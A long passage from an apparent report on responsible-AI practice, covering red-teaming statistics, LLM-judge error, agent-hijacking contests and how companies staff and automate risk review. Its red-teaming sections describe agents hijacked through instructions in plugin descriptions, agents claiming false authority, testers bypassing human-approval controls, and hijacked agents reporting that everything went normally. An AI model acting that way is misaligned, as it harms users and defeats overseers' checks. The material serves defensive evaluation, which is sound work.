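A system may still be vulnerable even if every attack in a test fails. If each attack had a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). A test with no successful attacks in 300 attempts therefore still allows a success rate near 1%, at which an attacker with 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 40% of the time.

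These calculations hold only if attempts are independent and equally likely to work. Suppose the retailer tests 100 different attacks. If each works 3% of the time, repeating any one of them 50 times will probably succeed at least once. If three always work and the other 97 never do, the average is still 3%, but repetition makes no difference. CAISI's results were between these two cases. After 25 attempts at each of its five tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every task had started with a 57% chance, 25 independent attempts would have raised the average to almost 100%, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. The retailer should report each attack's results separately, with the number of attempts.

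Two published attack success rates may also measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The first method had 392 chances to succeed with each harmful request, while the second had one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2, 50 times each, with a setting that made its answers more varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best specialised attack in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though the two studies used different judges. Much of an attack's apparent effectiveness may therefore come from repeated tries, and a fair comparison should give the plain request as many tries as the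 attack.

None of these rates estimates how often the system will fail in ordinary use, because the retailer's testers wrote 400 CVs they expected to cause trouble instead of sampling applications at random. If one applicant in 1,000 tried such an attack and 3% of these attempts worked, the agent would fail in about three of every 100,000 applications. But the test doesn't measure how many applicants will try, and real attackers may succeed more than 3% of the time because they can learn from each failure and share what works. To estimate the ordinary failure rate, the data scientist needs a random sample of real applications.

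### Dividing the work between people and software

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% were applications and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots (AI assistants). Testing everything by hand had become impractical, so the team built PyRIT, a free software framework that produces variations of a prompt, runs attacks over several turns of conversation and scores the answers.

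Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from this work, several of which concern how to divide it between software and people. Software can try many more variations than a person can, and can repeat each one to estimate how often it works. People have to decide which risks matter, plan attacks that exploit several parts of a system together, and recognise kinds of harm that nobody has defined yet. Standard benchmarks can't identify such harms because they measure known ones.

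People also have to judge output that requires specialist knowledge. A language model may recognise sexually explicit text reliably enough, but Microsoft's testers sometimes needed specialists to assess answers on subjects such as medicine. People who know the relevant languages and cultures are needed for the same reason. The team tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English and found that safety training in English carried over surprisingly well to the other three, but it couldn't assume the same for languages with less training data.

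One test combined the two kinds of work. Testers looked for gender bias in an image generator by writing prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying anyone's gender. They generated 50 images from each prompt and labelled the people in them by hand. Fifty images could reveal a pattern that a single image of a female secretary could not.

Microsoft also learned that attackers seldom need advanced mathematics. Simple methods often worked as well as attacks that use a model's internal values to calculate the best input, and those attacks usually require full access to the model. A small company can therefore start useful testing with a few people who know the product and its users. But Microsoft's paper is an account of its own work and includes no controlled comparison between people and software.

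*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares automated and manual attacks using records from Crucible, a platform where people attempt hacking challenges. Attempts that used some automation succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for manual attempts. The success rate was 76.9% for fully automated attempts and 63.1% for those that combined both methods. However, only 3–5% of users automated anything, and they may already have been more skilled. Each challenge also has a known goal, so these figures can't show whether software is better at finding unexpected harms.

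Whether manual or automated testing costs less depends on how many attempts a team needs. Each hand-written attempt takes a skilled person's time, while an automated tool costs more to set up but little for each extra attempt. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) concludes that automation saves time and money and makes testing more consistent, but still recommends human oversight. The savings shrink if people have to check thousands of outputs, so most teams also automate the judging.

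### When a language model is the judge

The automated judge is usually a second language model, as it was for the teaching chatbot, and it can miss a harmful output or flag a harmless one. Chouldechova and colleagues show how these errors affect the measured rate:

measured rate = (share of real successes it catches × true rate) + (share of failed attempts it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

Suppose the true success rate is 3%, and the judge catches 90% of real successes but wrongly flags 5% of failed attempts. The measured rate is then 0.9 × 3% + 0.05 × 97%, or about 7.6%. This is two and a half times the true rate, and nearly two-thirds of the reported successes are false alarms. When real successes are rare, wrongly flagging even a small share of the many failed attempts can produce more false alarms than there are real successes.

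If the team knows both error rates, it can correct for them to find the true rate. The data scientist can estimate the error rates by having people label a random sample of outputs, including some that the judge marked as safe. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a more elaborate version of this correction that can also account for a judge being more accurate on some kinds of output than others.

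A judge can also make one system look safer than another when they are equally safe. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems both truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each. Its errors are mostly missed harms for the first system and false alarms for the second, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, and a buyer would probably choose the first system.

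It is hard to predict which way a judge will err. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts checked 270 responses and found that the judge had missed 26 violations and raised 10 false alarms. The paper's other figures imply that the judge missed roughly 13% of the violations. The paper reports one in ten, but that is about the share of all responses, not of violations. In *SARSteer* (2025), a check of 500 samples found three misses and 43 false alarms. In all 43, the model had refused a request and then added something harmless, such as an explanation of the danger, and the judge apparently reacted to the topic.

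*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares the ratings of four automated judges with human ratings of more than 6,000 responses that attackers had obtained from four open models. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. That attack generates many answers and keeps the one that looks most harmful, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because sometimes they all made the same mistake.

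The result looks worse than it would in a typical test because people rated only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The researchers also couldn't use this sample to measure how much harm the first judge missed. The four judges date from 2024, and newer models may do better. Still, a team should check its judge on the outputs of its own test, because high accuracy on ordinary text may not carry over to the strange text that attacks often produce.

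The retailer can avoid the problem for some failures. For example, an engineer can write a few lines of code that compare the email addresses in the log with those on the application forms to check whether the agent emailed the wrong person. The log is also better evidence than the agent's final message, because a hijacked agent may report that everything went normally.

### Tests of agents in 2025 and 2026

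Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) added seven types of failure to a list the company had published 14 months earlier. Its red team had spent a year testing agents already in use. Some of the new types come from the way agents connect to other software. For example, a plugin's description may contain instructions that change what the agent does, or one agent may claim more authority than it has when dealing with another. In a long session, material that an attacker introduces early can influence decisions made much later, even though no single step looks suspicious.

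Testers also often bypassed controls that required a person's approval. Microsoft concludes that testing the model alone would miss several of these failures, and that testers need to follow a task from beginning to end. For the retailer, this means testing everything from the arrival of a CV to the outgoing email. Microsoft reports how often its testers saw each problem only in phrases such as "high frequency", so other companies can't use the account to estimate their own risk.

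*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes a month-long public contest in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents running on 22 different models to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.3%. The researchers then made a fixed test from the most effective attacks, and nearly all of the 19 models they tried broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. A low success rate per attempt therefore gave little protection against persistent attackers.

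CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) describes a later contest that CAISI helped analyse. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. Because each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, one failure would be weak evidence that a model is unsafe. The differences between models are more informative. Some failed far more often than others, and the more capable models were not always more secure.

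Attacks that worked on the more secure models also tended to work on the less secure ones, but the reverse was rarely true. A team with little money for testing could therefore start with attacks that have worked on the more secure models. Its security specialist would still need to write some attacks for the team's own product, since no contest included the retailer's email system.

### Reassurance without evidence

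Feffer and colleagues object that companies and governments use "red teaming" for almost any kind of test and then treat it as proof of safety. They compared public accounts of six exercises, on models including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bing Chat, and reviewed 104 research papers. In some exercises, testers had a specific goal, such as assessing risks to national security, while in others they looked for anything harmful. Testers with little time sometimes returned to a topic where bad output was easy to produce, leaving other risks untested.

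All six exercises found problems, but none led the company to withhold the model. Companies published examples of harmful output in only three cases, and it was often unclear whether the fixes had worked. Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red teaming as a remedy for every risk "verges on security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them.

This criticism applies to the early years of testing generative AI and relies on what companies chose to publish. Releasing a system after testing isn't evidence of failure if the company fixed the faults first. Feffer and colleagues also note that every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They object mainly to vague claims about the practice and don't recommend abandoning it.

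One reply is to fix the contents of the report in advance. Feffer and colleagues offer a list of questions for before, during and after the exercise. They cover the version tested, the level of risk the company will accept, the testers' backgrounds and resources, the cost, and who will carry out the repairs. Chouldechova and colleagues would add an exact definition of success and the judge's error rates for each system. Applied to the retailer, a short report might read:

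- Version: the agent as of 3 May, with its email filter switched on.
- Testers: two security specialists from outside the company and one recruiter, for five days.
- Attempts: 40 attacks, ten times each, on a copy of the system.
- Success: the agent sends personal details to anyone other than the applicant they belong to.
- Result: 12 successes, all from two of the attacks.
- Not tested: CVs in languages other than English, and attacks by the retailer's own staff.
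- Repair: an engineer limits the addresses to which the agent can write by 20 May.
- Retest: the same testers repeat all 40 attacks and write ten new ones by 27 May.

The line on what the team did not test is especially useful because without it, a manager may assume the test covered everything. Reporting that two attacks caused all the failures is also more informative than reporting only "3%", because the engineer can start with those two.

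The other response is to retest, which shows whether a repair worked. If the two successful attacks now fail but some of the ten new ones succeed, the engineer has probably blocked particular wording without fixing the weakness. The product manager should set aside time for retesting before setting the launch date, because a test that ends two days before launch leaves no time for repairs.

Neither reply prevents a company from choosing an easy test and reporting it in full. Companies have good reason to keep some details private, since a published attack can help other attackers. But they can publish the number of attempts, the areas they did not test and the results of the retest without revealing how any attack works.

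### The strain on testers

Testers have to read harmful output to find it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares them with content moderators, emergency workers and others whose repeated exposure to disturbing material can lead to lasting psychological symptoms and substance abuse. Testers also have to look for worse and worse material to succeed at their job.

Adversarial testers help produce the harmful content they review, unlike content moderators, who review what other people have made. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that testers role-play with a model to elicit harmful text and may have to play an abusive person. In *AURA* (2024), a study of people who work with harmful content, workers who were better at red teaming could feel worse about what they had made a model produce. One preferred to work from a prepared list of prompts because they could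 then think, "I didn't come up with this".

A prepared list may spare testers some guilt, but it also limits their inventiveness, which is the main reason to use human testers. A manager could alternate between testing from a list and open-ended testing. Other protective measures include content warnings, regular breaks, and letting testers choose their topics or refuse some of them. Software can also blur images. People in the *AURA* study tended to find blurring more useful the longer they viewed such content without a break. This suggests that workers value blurring, but it doesn't show that blurring prevents lasting harm.

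Bullwinkel and colleagues want red teams to have mental health support and a way to stop when they need to. Automated judges can reduce how much people read, but someone still has to check the judges' decisions and review the doubtful cases, which may include some of the most disturbing. The product manager therefore needs to schedule time for slower work and make sure that testers can refuse a topic without losing pay. Paying outside testers for each harmful output would give them a strong reason to continue when they should stop.

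## Who carries out the steps inside companies

The retailer's product manager now has many duties, from checking the impact assessment to scheduling breaks for testers. In a real company, this manager would also have a launch date to meet and might have no training in responsible AI. Since about 2019, researchers have been asking people who build AI systems who does this work and what makes it difficult.

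### From advocates to job titles

Much of what researchers have learned from practitioners is in the review of 161 studies that Deng and colleagues published in August 2026. They searched computer science databases and specialised ones such as PubMed, then followed citations until no new papers turned up. They kept peer-reviewed papers in which researchers gathered evidence directly from people in industry. The papers date from 2019 to 2025. Most of the evidence is what practitioners say they do. Researchers held interviews in 106 of the papers, with 27 participants on average. Only three papers used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher observes people at work, and only two reported controlled experiments.

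The evidence is also mostly about Western companies. Deng and colleagues report in one place that 130 of the 161 papers include participants from the United States, and in another that 38% of studies recruited there. They don't explain the difference, but Americans are the largest group by either count. Only nine papers include anyone from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have written studies that met the review's criteria, so they were partly summarising their own work.

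Researchers have found that before about 2022, individual advocates inside companies usually started responsible-AI work on their own initiative and improvised the methods. Since 2023, researchers have more often met people with job titles for this work, such as responsible AI engineer, AI ethics specialist or policy analyst.

Many participants in the early studies had never tested for fairness. Others had found a bias by chance or started checking after an informal chat with a colleague. Some companies told staff to deal with public scandals, and preferably avoid them, instead of looking for harmful bias. Several studies since 2023 describe in-house testing procedures, and some developers now test for fairness out of habit, especially where their employer helps them learn the tools. User researchers now also contribute what they hear from users about demeaning or stereotyped outputs.

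Explainability, or giving people an understandable reason for a model's output, has followed a similar course. In one early study, 22 practitioners in various roles described making up their own methods. German practitioners interviewed more recently had to meet formal requirements from regulators, clients and their own companies' risk managers. In healthcare and finance, companies now more often assign somebody to design the explanations.

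Documentation used to be voluntary, and teams that had not recorded why they chose a metric later struggled to explain their results. In a few recent studies, companies count good documentation towards employees' performance targets, which is a better incentive than goodwill for such tedious work. Some teams also maintain a database of failures that users have reported.

Part of this contrast could come from the samples, because a researcher who recruits people with "responsible AI" in their job title will naturally hear about established procedures. The researcher Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. By the second interview, they thought people in the field were taking AI ethics more seriously. This is good evidence that attitudes changed, but it doesn't show that anyone was doing more testing.

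A few studies cover finance, human resources and healthcare, where discrimination or privacy law already applies. Companies in these studies often listed fairness testing as a formal requirement but rarely assigned it to people with the expertise to do it.

### Missing skills and low priority

More than 120 of the 161 papers describe practitioners who lack the knowledge or training for responsible AI tasks, including people whose job is to do them. For example, several groups of researchers met practitioners who wanted to use fairness software but didn't understand the difference between two common measures, disparate impact and equal opportunity. Disparate impact compares how often each group gets a favourable result. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison, but only among people who deserve a favourable result.

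The choice of fairness metric could reverse the retailer's conclusion. Suppose 360 of 400 applicants have unbroken work histories and 40 have taken career breaks. The tool puts 18 of the first group and two of the second in its top 20, which is 5% of each group, so there is no disparate impact. But a recruiter who read every CV would have picked 16 from the first group and four from the second. The tool selected 15 of those 16 but only one of those four, so its equal opportunity scores are 94% for the first group and 25% for the second.

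Some practitioners ran every measure in the software without understanding them, then picked some to argue that a model was fair. Naming the measure in the release criteria before testing would prevent this if the person who names it understands the choice.

More than 120 papers also report that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than building and launching products. The people who do this work often have to fit evaluations into whatever time the product team has left, so their checks are superficial. Managers resist when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Some employees choose other projects for this reason, and those who stay often take on tasks outside their role and burn out. These counts show how often researchers came across a problem, not how many companies have it. Still, the complaints run from 2019 to 2025, so the new job titles have not ended them.

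A job title also doesn't determine who owns a particular document, and ownership often remains unclear. For example, after the retailer retrains its tool, the data scientist may expect the product manager to update the model card, while the product manager assumes the data scientist has already done it.

Start-ups have the same problems but fewer people to deal with them. A 2021 study found that people in small businesses and start-ups recognised the importance of testing for bias, but the pressure to survive left them little capacity to do it. If a start-up has eight employees and nine months of money left, assigning one of them to fairness testing uses an eighth of its staff, whereas a large technology company may have a dedicated team. Deng and colleagues consider it an open question how a start-up could keep someone clearly responsible for this work over time.

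Legal risk is one of the strongest arguments practitioners have for persuading managers to support responsible-AI work. Companies often start hiring and writing policies when they only expect a law, so the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules until at least December 2027 may have weakened the case for hiring in 2026. Customer demand can also persuade managers. In two recent studies, explainability work gained support once managers could see that customers wanted it.

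### Product managers and user researchers as go-betweens

Specialists in different jobs often can't use each other's work. According to Deng and colleagues, data scientists and engineers tend to lack training in explaining a fairness test to designers or compliance staff. People with a background in law or ethics struggle to turn a policy into instructions engineers can follow. User researchers and product or programme managers often end up passing information between these groups.

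At the retailer, a user researcher might hear recruiters complain that the scores seem arbitrary, which is too vague for an engineer to act on. The researcher could watch the recruiters for a morning, find that they distrust the tool mainly when two similar CVs get different scores, and ask the engineer to show which parts of each CV affected the result. If the engineer replied that the model can't do this reliably, the researcher would have to explain that to the recruiters and look for another solution.

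Many product managers and compliance staff told researchers they felt unprepared for this role. In workshops, user researchers and product managers who tried to plan fairness testing often underestimated the resources it would take and the limits of the technology.

Companies can also overlook the people who do this work. Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues (2023) consulted 90 people, most of them at Microsoft, for *Responsible AI Maturity Model* and identified collaboration as the main factor in how well an organisation practises responsible AI. They add that collaboration often goes unnoticed because it is hard to measure. In less mature teams, engineers bring in user researchers late, to improve the look of the interface, or decide that user research takes too long and do it themselves.

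A go-between who passes on an objection may have no power to act on it. The retailer's product manager has some power, but also has a launch date to meet and so may soften bad news for the reviewers. The user researcher has less reason to soften it. Inviting the researcher to the release meeting would let the reviewers hear the objection first-hand.

### Three ways to staff the work

A company can hire a central team of specialists, train volunteers inside its product teams, or write the duties into every job. Deng and colleagues cite no trial comparing these arrangements, so the table is a judgement based on the problems practitioners report.

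| Arrangement | Speed | Expertise | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central specialist team | Slow when many products need review at once | Deep knowledge of testing, law and ethics, but less of each product | High, if the team reports to someone outside the product's management |
| Trained volunteers in product teams | Quick for routine questions | Good knowledge of the product; training varies, and leaves with the volunteer | Low, because the product's manager also decides the volunteer's workload and promotion |
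| Duties in every job | Quick once people have learned the tasks | Shallow unless each role gets its own training | Very low, because people check their own work |

The main weakness of a central team is that reviews can pile up. Microsoft's nearly 2,500 reviews in a year come to about ten per working day. If each took one specialist two days, the company would need 20 full-time reviewers. A central team that falls behind will either delay launches or start approving products after a quick look.

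Volunteers cost less and are easy to reach, but an arrangement that relies on them can collapse when two or three people change jobs. In the maturity model, work that depends on a few passionate individuals is at level 2 of five, and work driven by passionate teams in parts of the company is at level 3.

At level 5, responsible AI is a normal part of everyone's work. Every AI team has an incentive to do it, and the company doesn't release a product until it has dealt with at least the major known risks. This leaves open who checks the work. A data scientist who runs the fairness test and gets a bonus for launching on time has a reason to stop looking for problems once the results are good enough.

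Vorvoreanu and colleagues describe a model with five levels for each of 24 aspects of an organisation, from leadership to monitoring. They drafted it from 47 interviews and refined it with help from 56 experts at Microsoft. Part of the model covers how specialists and product teams work together. At the lowest level, a specialist makes impossible promises, such as making a system fair in a week, or frightens the team with a list of dire risks. At the next level, nobody has agreed who is responsible for what, so the team may expect the specialist to do everything. The specialist may also make so many recommendations that the team gives up. At the higher levels, the specialist takes the team's deadlines into account, tells the team that it need not fix every risk, and writes down what each side has agreed to do.

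A company could use these descriptions in a meeting without believing in the levels. The model describes an ideal, and Vorvoreanu and colleagues expected most organisations to be near the bottom. They advised against calculating an overall score. They had not yet tried the model with product teams and offered no evidence that a company at level 4 causes less harm than one at level 2. A peer-reviewed version, *Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model* (2025), describes the work more modestly as an "initial step" towards a maturity model.

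Large companies can combine these arrangements. Microsoft describes its structure as a hub and spokes. The hub consists of the senior leadership team, the Office of Responsible AI and an advisory committee called Aether, and the spokes are other parts of the company, which do the rest of the work. This is a sensible compromise because a trained colleague can answer a routine question the same day, specialists can concentrate on difficult cases, and somebody outside the product team can still refuse a release.

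The retailer is too small for a hub. It could train its product manager and one engineer, pay an outside specialist for a few days before each major release, and have a manager from another department approve the result. The specialist would know the methods but not the company, so the user researcher should explain how recruiters use the scores in practice.

### Building on another company's model

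All of these arrangements depend on someone in the company being able to do the work. A team that rents a language model can't retrain the model at will or inspect most of its training data, even if the team hires more specialists.

Suppose the retailer buys its ranking tool from a software vendor that built it on a third company's language model. The vendor wants to check whether the tool is less accurate for people over 55, but only the retailer has applicants' ages. The model's developer could correct a bias but never sees the applications. Deng and colleagues report this pattern across the industry and cite a 2023 study by Cobbe and others, who call the result an "accountability horizon". Each company can see only a short way along the supply chain, and beyond that point it becomes unclear who is responsible.

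| Step | Who can do it | What that company needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Record where the model's training data came from | Model developer | Nothing, but the others need a copy of the record |
| Test accuracy by age | Retailer | Test software from the vendor |
| Change the model | Model developer | Examples of the failures, with personal details removed |
| Change the instructions and filters around the model | Vendor | The retailer's test results |
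| Stop using the scores | Retailer | Notice of known faults |

The retailer can run the vendor's test software on its own computers and return only the number of errors for each age group, so it does not have to send applicants' ages to anyone. The two companies should agree on this in the contract, because the vendor may otherwise be reluctant to hand over the software.

The maturity model can help the retailer compare suppliers. At level 2, a supplier gives customers superficial documents and leaves them to arrange human oversight and final testing without guidance. At level 4, the supplier also trains customers to manage failures. At level 5, it has a written plan for unforeseen failures, including how it will roll back the system and notify customers. The retailer could ask to see that plan before signing a contract.

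The retailer will still be unable to perform some steps. It should record each one, which company could perform it, and what evidence that company supplied. A named manager at the retailer should then accept the remaining risk or decide not to use the tool. The vendor can't make that decision because it doesn't know the consequences of wrongly rejecting an applicant.

Similar gaps can arise inside a large company when one department builds a model and another puts it into a product. Researchers have paid limited attention to these chains, although generative AI has made them much more common.

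### When software does the reviewing

A company with too few reviewers may be tempted to automate the review. Until 2025, people did nearly all of Meta's reviews of new features for risks to privacy, children and public debate. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, based on internal documents, that the company intended to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

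Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and, in most cases, receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. Once the team confirms that it has met these requirements, it can launch, whereas under the old process it had to wait for the risk assessors' approval. People still review some projects, for instance when a risk is new or the team wants more advice, but the product team now decides whether to ask for a review.

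Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. However, the documents showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Meta gave a similar account to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, saying that automation would start with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security, but only for questions that need no nuanced discussion. The system would send any issue it flagged or didn't cover to a person.

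Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, accepted that some automation could help but objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts. Their managers judge them partly on how quickly they launch products. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, thought a company that wants both speed and quality needs more AI, with people checking it, because people can review only so much in a given time.

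Both have a point, and much depends on how the system identifies a low-risk project. It relies on the product team's answers, and a team will leave out a risk it hasn't noticed. Human assessors used to be the most likely to notice such risks.

A small random audit misses most of the risky changes that screening software approves. Suppose a company makes 1,000 product changes a month, 30 of them seriously risky. The software refers 100 to human reviewers, including 24 of the risky ones, and approves the other 900. If auditors recheck a random 5% of those 900, there is nearly a three-in-four chance that they will find none of the six risky changes. Over a year, the software will approve 72 risky changes, and the auditors can expect to find three or four. That is enough to show the company that its questionnaire has a gap, but not to prevent most of the harm. Auditors would do better to choose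 projects that resemble past failures and add a smaller random sample to look for unexpected problems.

In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, reportedly more than 100 (Radical Compliance, *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*). The cuts included product risk programme managers (GRC Report, *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*). *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Michel Protti, the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, explained that technology could now handle routine processes. The cuts therefore left fewer specialists to take the cases that the software refers to people. None of these accounts measures whether more harmful features have reached users since.

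Meta's content moderation offers a partial comparison, though it deals with users' posts and is separate from product review. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that employees complained in November 2026 that AI moderators missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Meta responded that its latest systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average when acting against posts that break its rules. Both statements could be true, because an average over all posts can hide poor results in a less common language.

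### When software writes the code as well

Automated review is also spreading because AI now produces more code than people can read. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that its model, Claude, wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The figure doesn't measure how much of that code a person examined before it went into use.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) reports that over a year, the average code change at Meta roughly doubled in size and each developer made 51% more changes, which together imply about three times as much code per developer. AI agents accounted for over 80% of the growth, and the share of changes that received a timely review fell.

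Meta uses a system called RADAR to review code changes. It first sorts each change by who or what wrote it and excludes ineligible types. It then applies fixed rules and a trained model that predicts risk, has a language model review the code, and runs final automatic checks. By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put over 331,000 of them, about 62%, into use. These changes caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often as other changes, and developers reversed them a third as often.

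The comparison favors RADAR because Meta designed it to select low-risk changes, which should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. Randomly assigning half of the eligible changes to human reviewers would allow a more informative comparison. RADAR checks whether code is likely to break something, so a feature could pass every check and still treat one group of users unfairly.

Other figures from Meta are less encouraging. InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters investigation, reports that changes to Meta's internal code rose by 220% in a year, while new or updated features that reached users rose by 36%. Major technical incidents and possible data leaks increased by 40%, and the time staff spent fixing them increased by 70%.

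If all these figures cover the same period, incidents per code change fell by more than half, and incidents per feature hardly changed. Individual changes may therefore have been no riskier than before. But staff had more incidents to fix in total, and each took about a fifth longer. A company that plans its review staff around the risk of a single change could easily have too few people to handle the total number of incidents.

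Meta had considered cutting some teams by up to 60% and giving much of their work to AI agents. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company cancelled a second round of layoffs when the agents performed worse than expected. InternetUA adds that employees had rebelled against the plan.

### Who answers for an automated step

Suppose the retailer uses an automated questionnaire of its own. An engineer wants the recruitment agent to read applicants' public social media pages. One question is whether the feature collects new private information. The engineer answers "no", because anyone can see the pages, and the software approves the feature. The agent then starts marking down applicants who have posted about an illness.

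If nobody is responsible for the step, the engineer, the person who wrote the question, and the product manager can all blame the software. The engineer answered a badly worded question honestly, its writer had never thought of social media, and the product manager trusted the approval.

The retailer can avoid this by dividing responsibility before it automates anything. The engineer is responsible for the accuracy of the facts, and a named lawyer or privacy specialist is responsible for the questions and the rules that turn answers into decisions. The product manager remains responsible for the release, just as if a person had reviewed the feature, so it is reasonable for the product manager to ask for a human review whenever the instant decision seems too easy.

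The owner of the rules also needs time to maintain them. After the problem with social media, the owner should reword the question and search earlier questionnaires for other projects that relied on public information. Software has an advantage here over a human reviewer, who may not remember a similar case from a year ago. The search works only if the system stores every answer, the version of the question and the name of the person who replied.

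The same division works for code. If Claude or another model writes a change and a second model reviews it, an engineer should still own the change and be able to explain what it is for. An engineer who approves 60 changes a day can't explain all of them. The manager then has to reduce the number, reserve human review for changes that could hurt somebody, or accept responsibility for the changes nobody read.

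### The deadline of 31 December 2026

Six of the largest American AI companies have each promised to form a team for some of this work. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. On 3 December, each company promised to set up its own model safety team and engage an outside auditor by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

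By the same date, they are to announce how they will introduce internal controls, for example to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review their compliance.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no date by which the auditors must finish. The published wording also sets no minimum size for the internal team. A company that already employs safety researchers could probably meet the deadline by relabeling some of them as that team.

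Deng and colleagues warn of this outcome more generally, citing legal research on American employers who responded to anti-discrimination law by creating personnel departments and procedures. Courts often accepted these as evidence of good faith even when little else had changed. To avoid repeating this with AI, Deng and colleagues recommend that companies give responsible AI work its own staff, clear decision-making authority and a way to raise concerns with more senior people.

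It is hard to judge how far the six companies already do this, because most of the 161 studies concern older kinds of AI. Deng and colleagues call for research inside leading developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. In January, the companies could most usefully publish whom the new team reports to, whether it can delay a release, and how often it has delayed one.

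## Evidence that the frameworks change what teams build

The case for a framework rests on four claims: teams use it, people find it usable, it changes their decisions, and it reduces harm. Evidence for one doesn't establish the next. A company can set up a responsible AI team, give every project an impact assessment and still release the same products it would have released without them. A retailer's staff could fill in every form correctly and still build a hiring tool that overlooks good applicants with career breaks.

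### What would count as evidence

| Claim | Study that would support it | Result that would count at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Teams use the framework | A check of dated records from a random sample of projects | 45 of 50 projects have an impact assessment older than their code |
| People find it usable | Observation of people in each job using it for a real task | Product managers and engineers complete the form correctly without help |
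| It changes decisions | A comparison of similar teams, randomly assigned to use it or not | Teams with the framework more often change their data, design or launch date |
| It reduces harm | The same comparison, continued after release | Their tools wrongly exclude fewer good applicants |

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, use "effectiveness" for the last two claims, meaning that a tool produces the result its makers want where people use it. They distinguish this from efficacy, which means only that the tool can work under ideal conditions. For example, an engineer may find it easy to document a dataset during a study but be unable to persuade a manager to allow time for it at work.

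They recommend that a tool's makers write down a theory of change, the chain of steps from using the tool to achieving its goal. For a datasheet, the steps might be that the people who create a dataset record the relevant facts, engineers read them before choosing the data, and teams then use the data only for suitable tasks. Each step can fail separately. Boyd's experiment with the shop photos mainly tested one step in the middle, whether readers notice a problem.

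The claim that teams use frameworks has the most support. In their review, Deng and colleagues report that participants in early studies had often never heard of the tools researchers showed them, while many in recent studies already used such tools and had adapted them to their own work. But this evidence is mostly self-reported. A 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives, also covered in the review, found that organisations still struggled to put published guidelines into practice.

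### The review of 226 tools

Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, looked for evidence of testing in a much larger collection. They narrowed 1,313 papers to 226 tools that give concrete guidance and make clear who should use them or which stage they concern. The tools include checklists, datasheets, model cards and software for measuring fairness.

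Only 82 of the 226 tools (36.3%) came with any evidence of validation, meaning a check that people can use the tool or that it has the promised effect. A pilot in a real organisation counted, but so did a test of the tool's code or an invented case showing how someone might use it. Model cards counted as validated because of two hypothetical cases. 36.3% is therefore a generous estimate of the share of tools that had a realistic trial before publication, though other researchers may have tested some of the remaining tools later.

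Kuehnert and colleagues placed each tool on a grid of six roles and nine stages. The table shows the share of the 82 validated tools that address each stage. The shares add up to more than 100% because a tool can address several stages.

| Stage | Share of validated tools |
|---|---|
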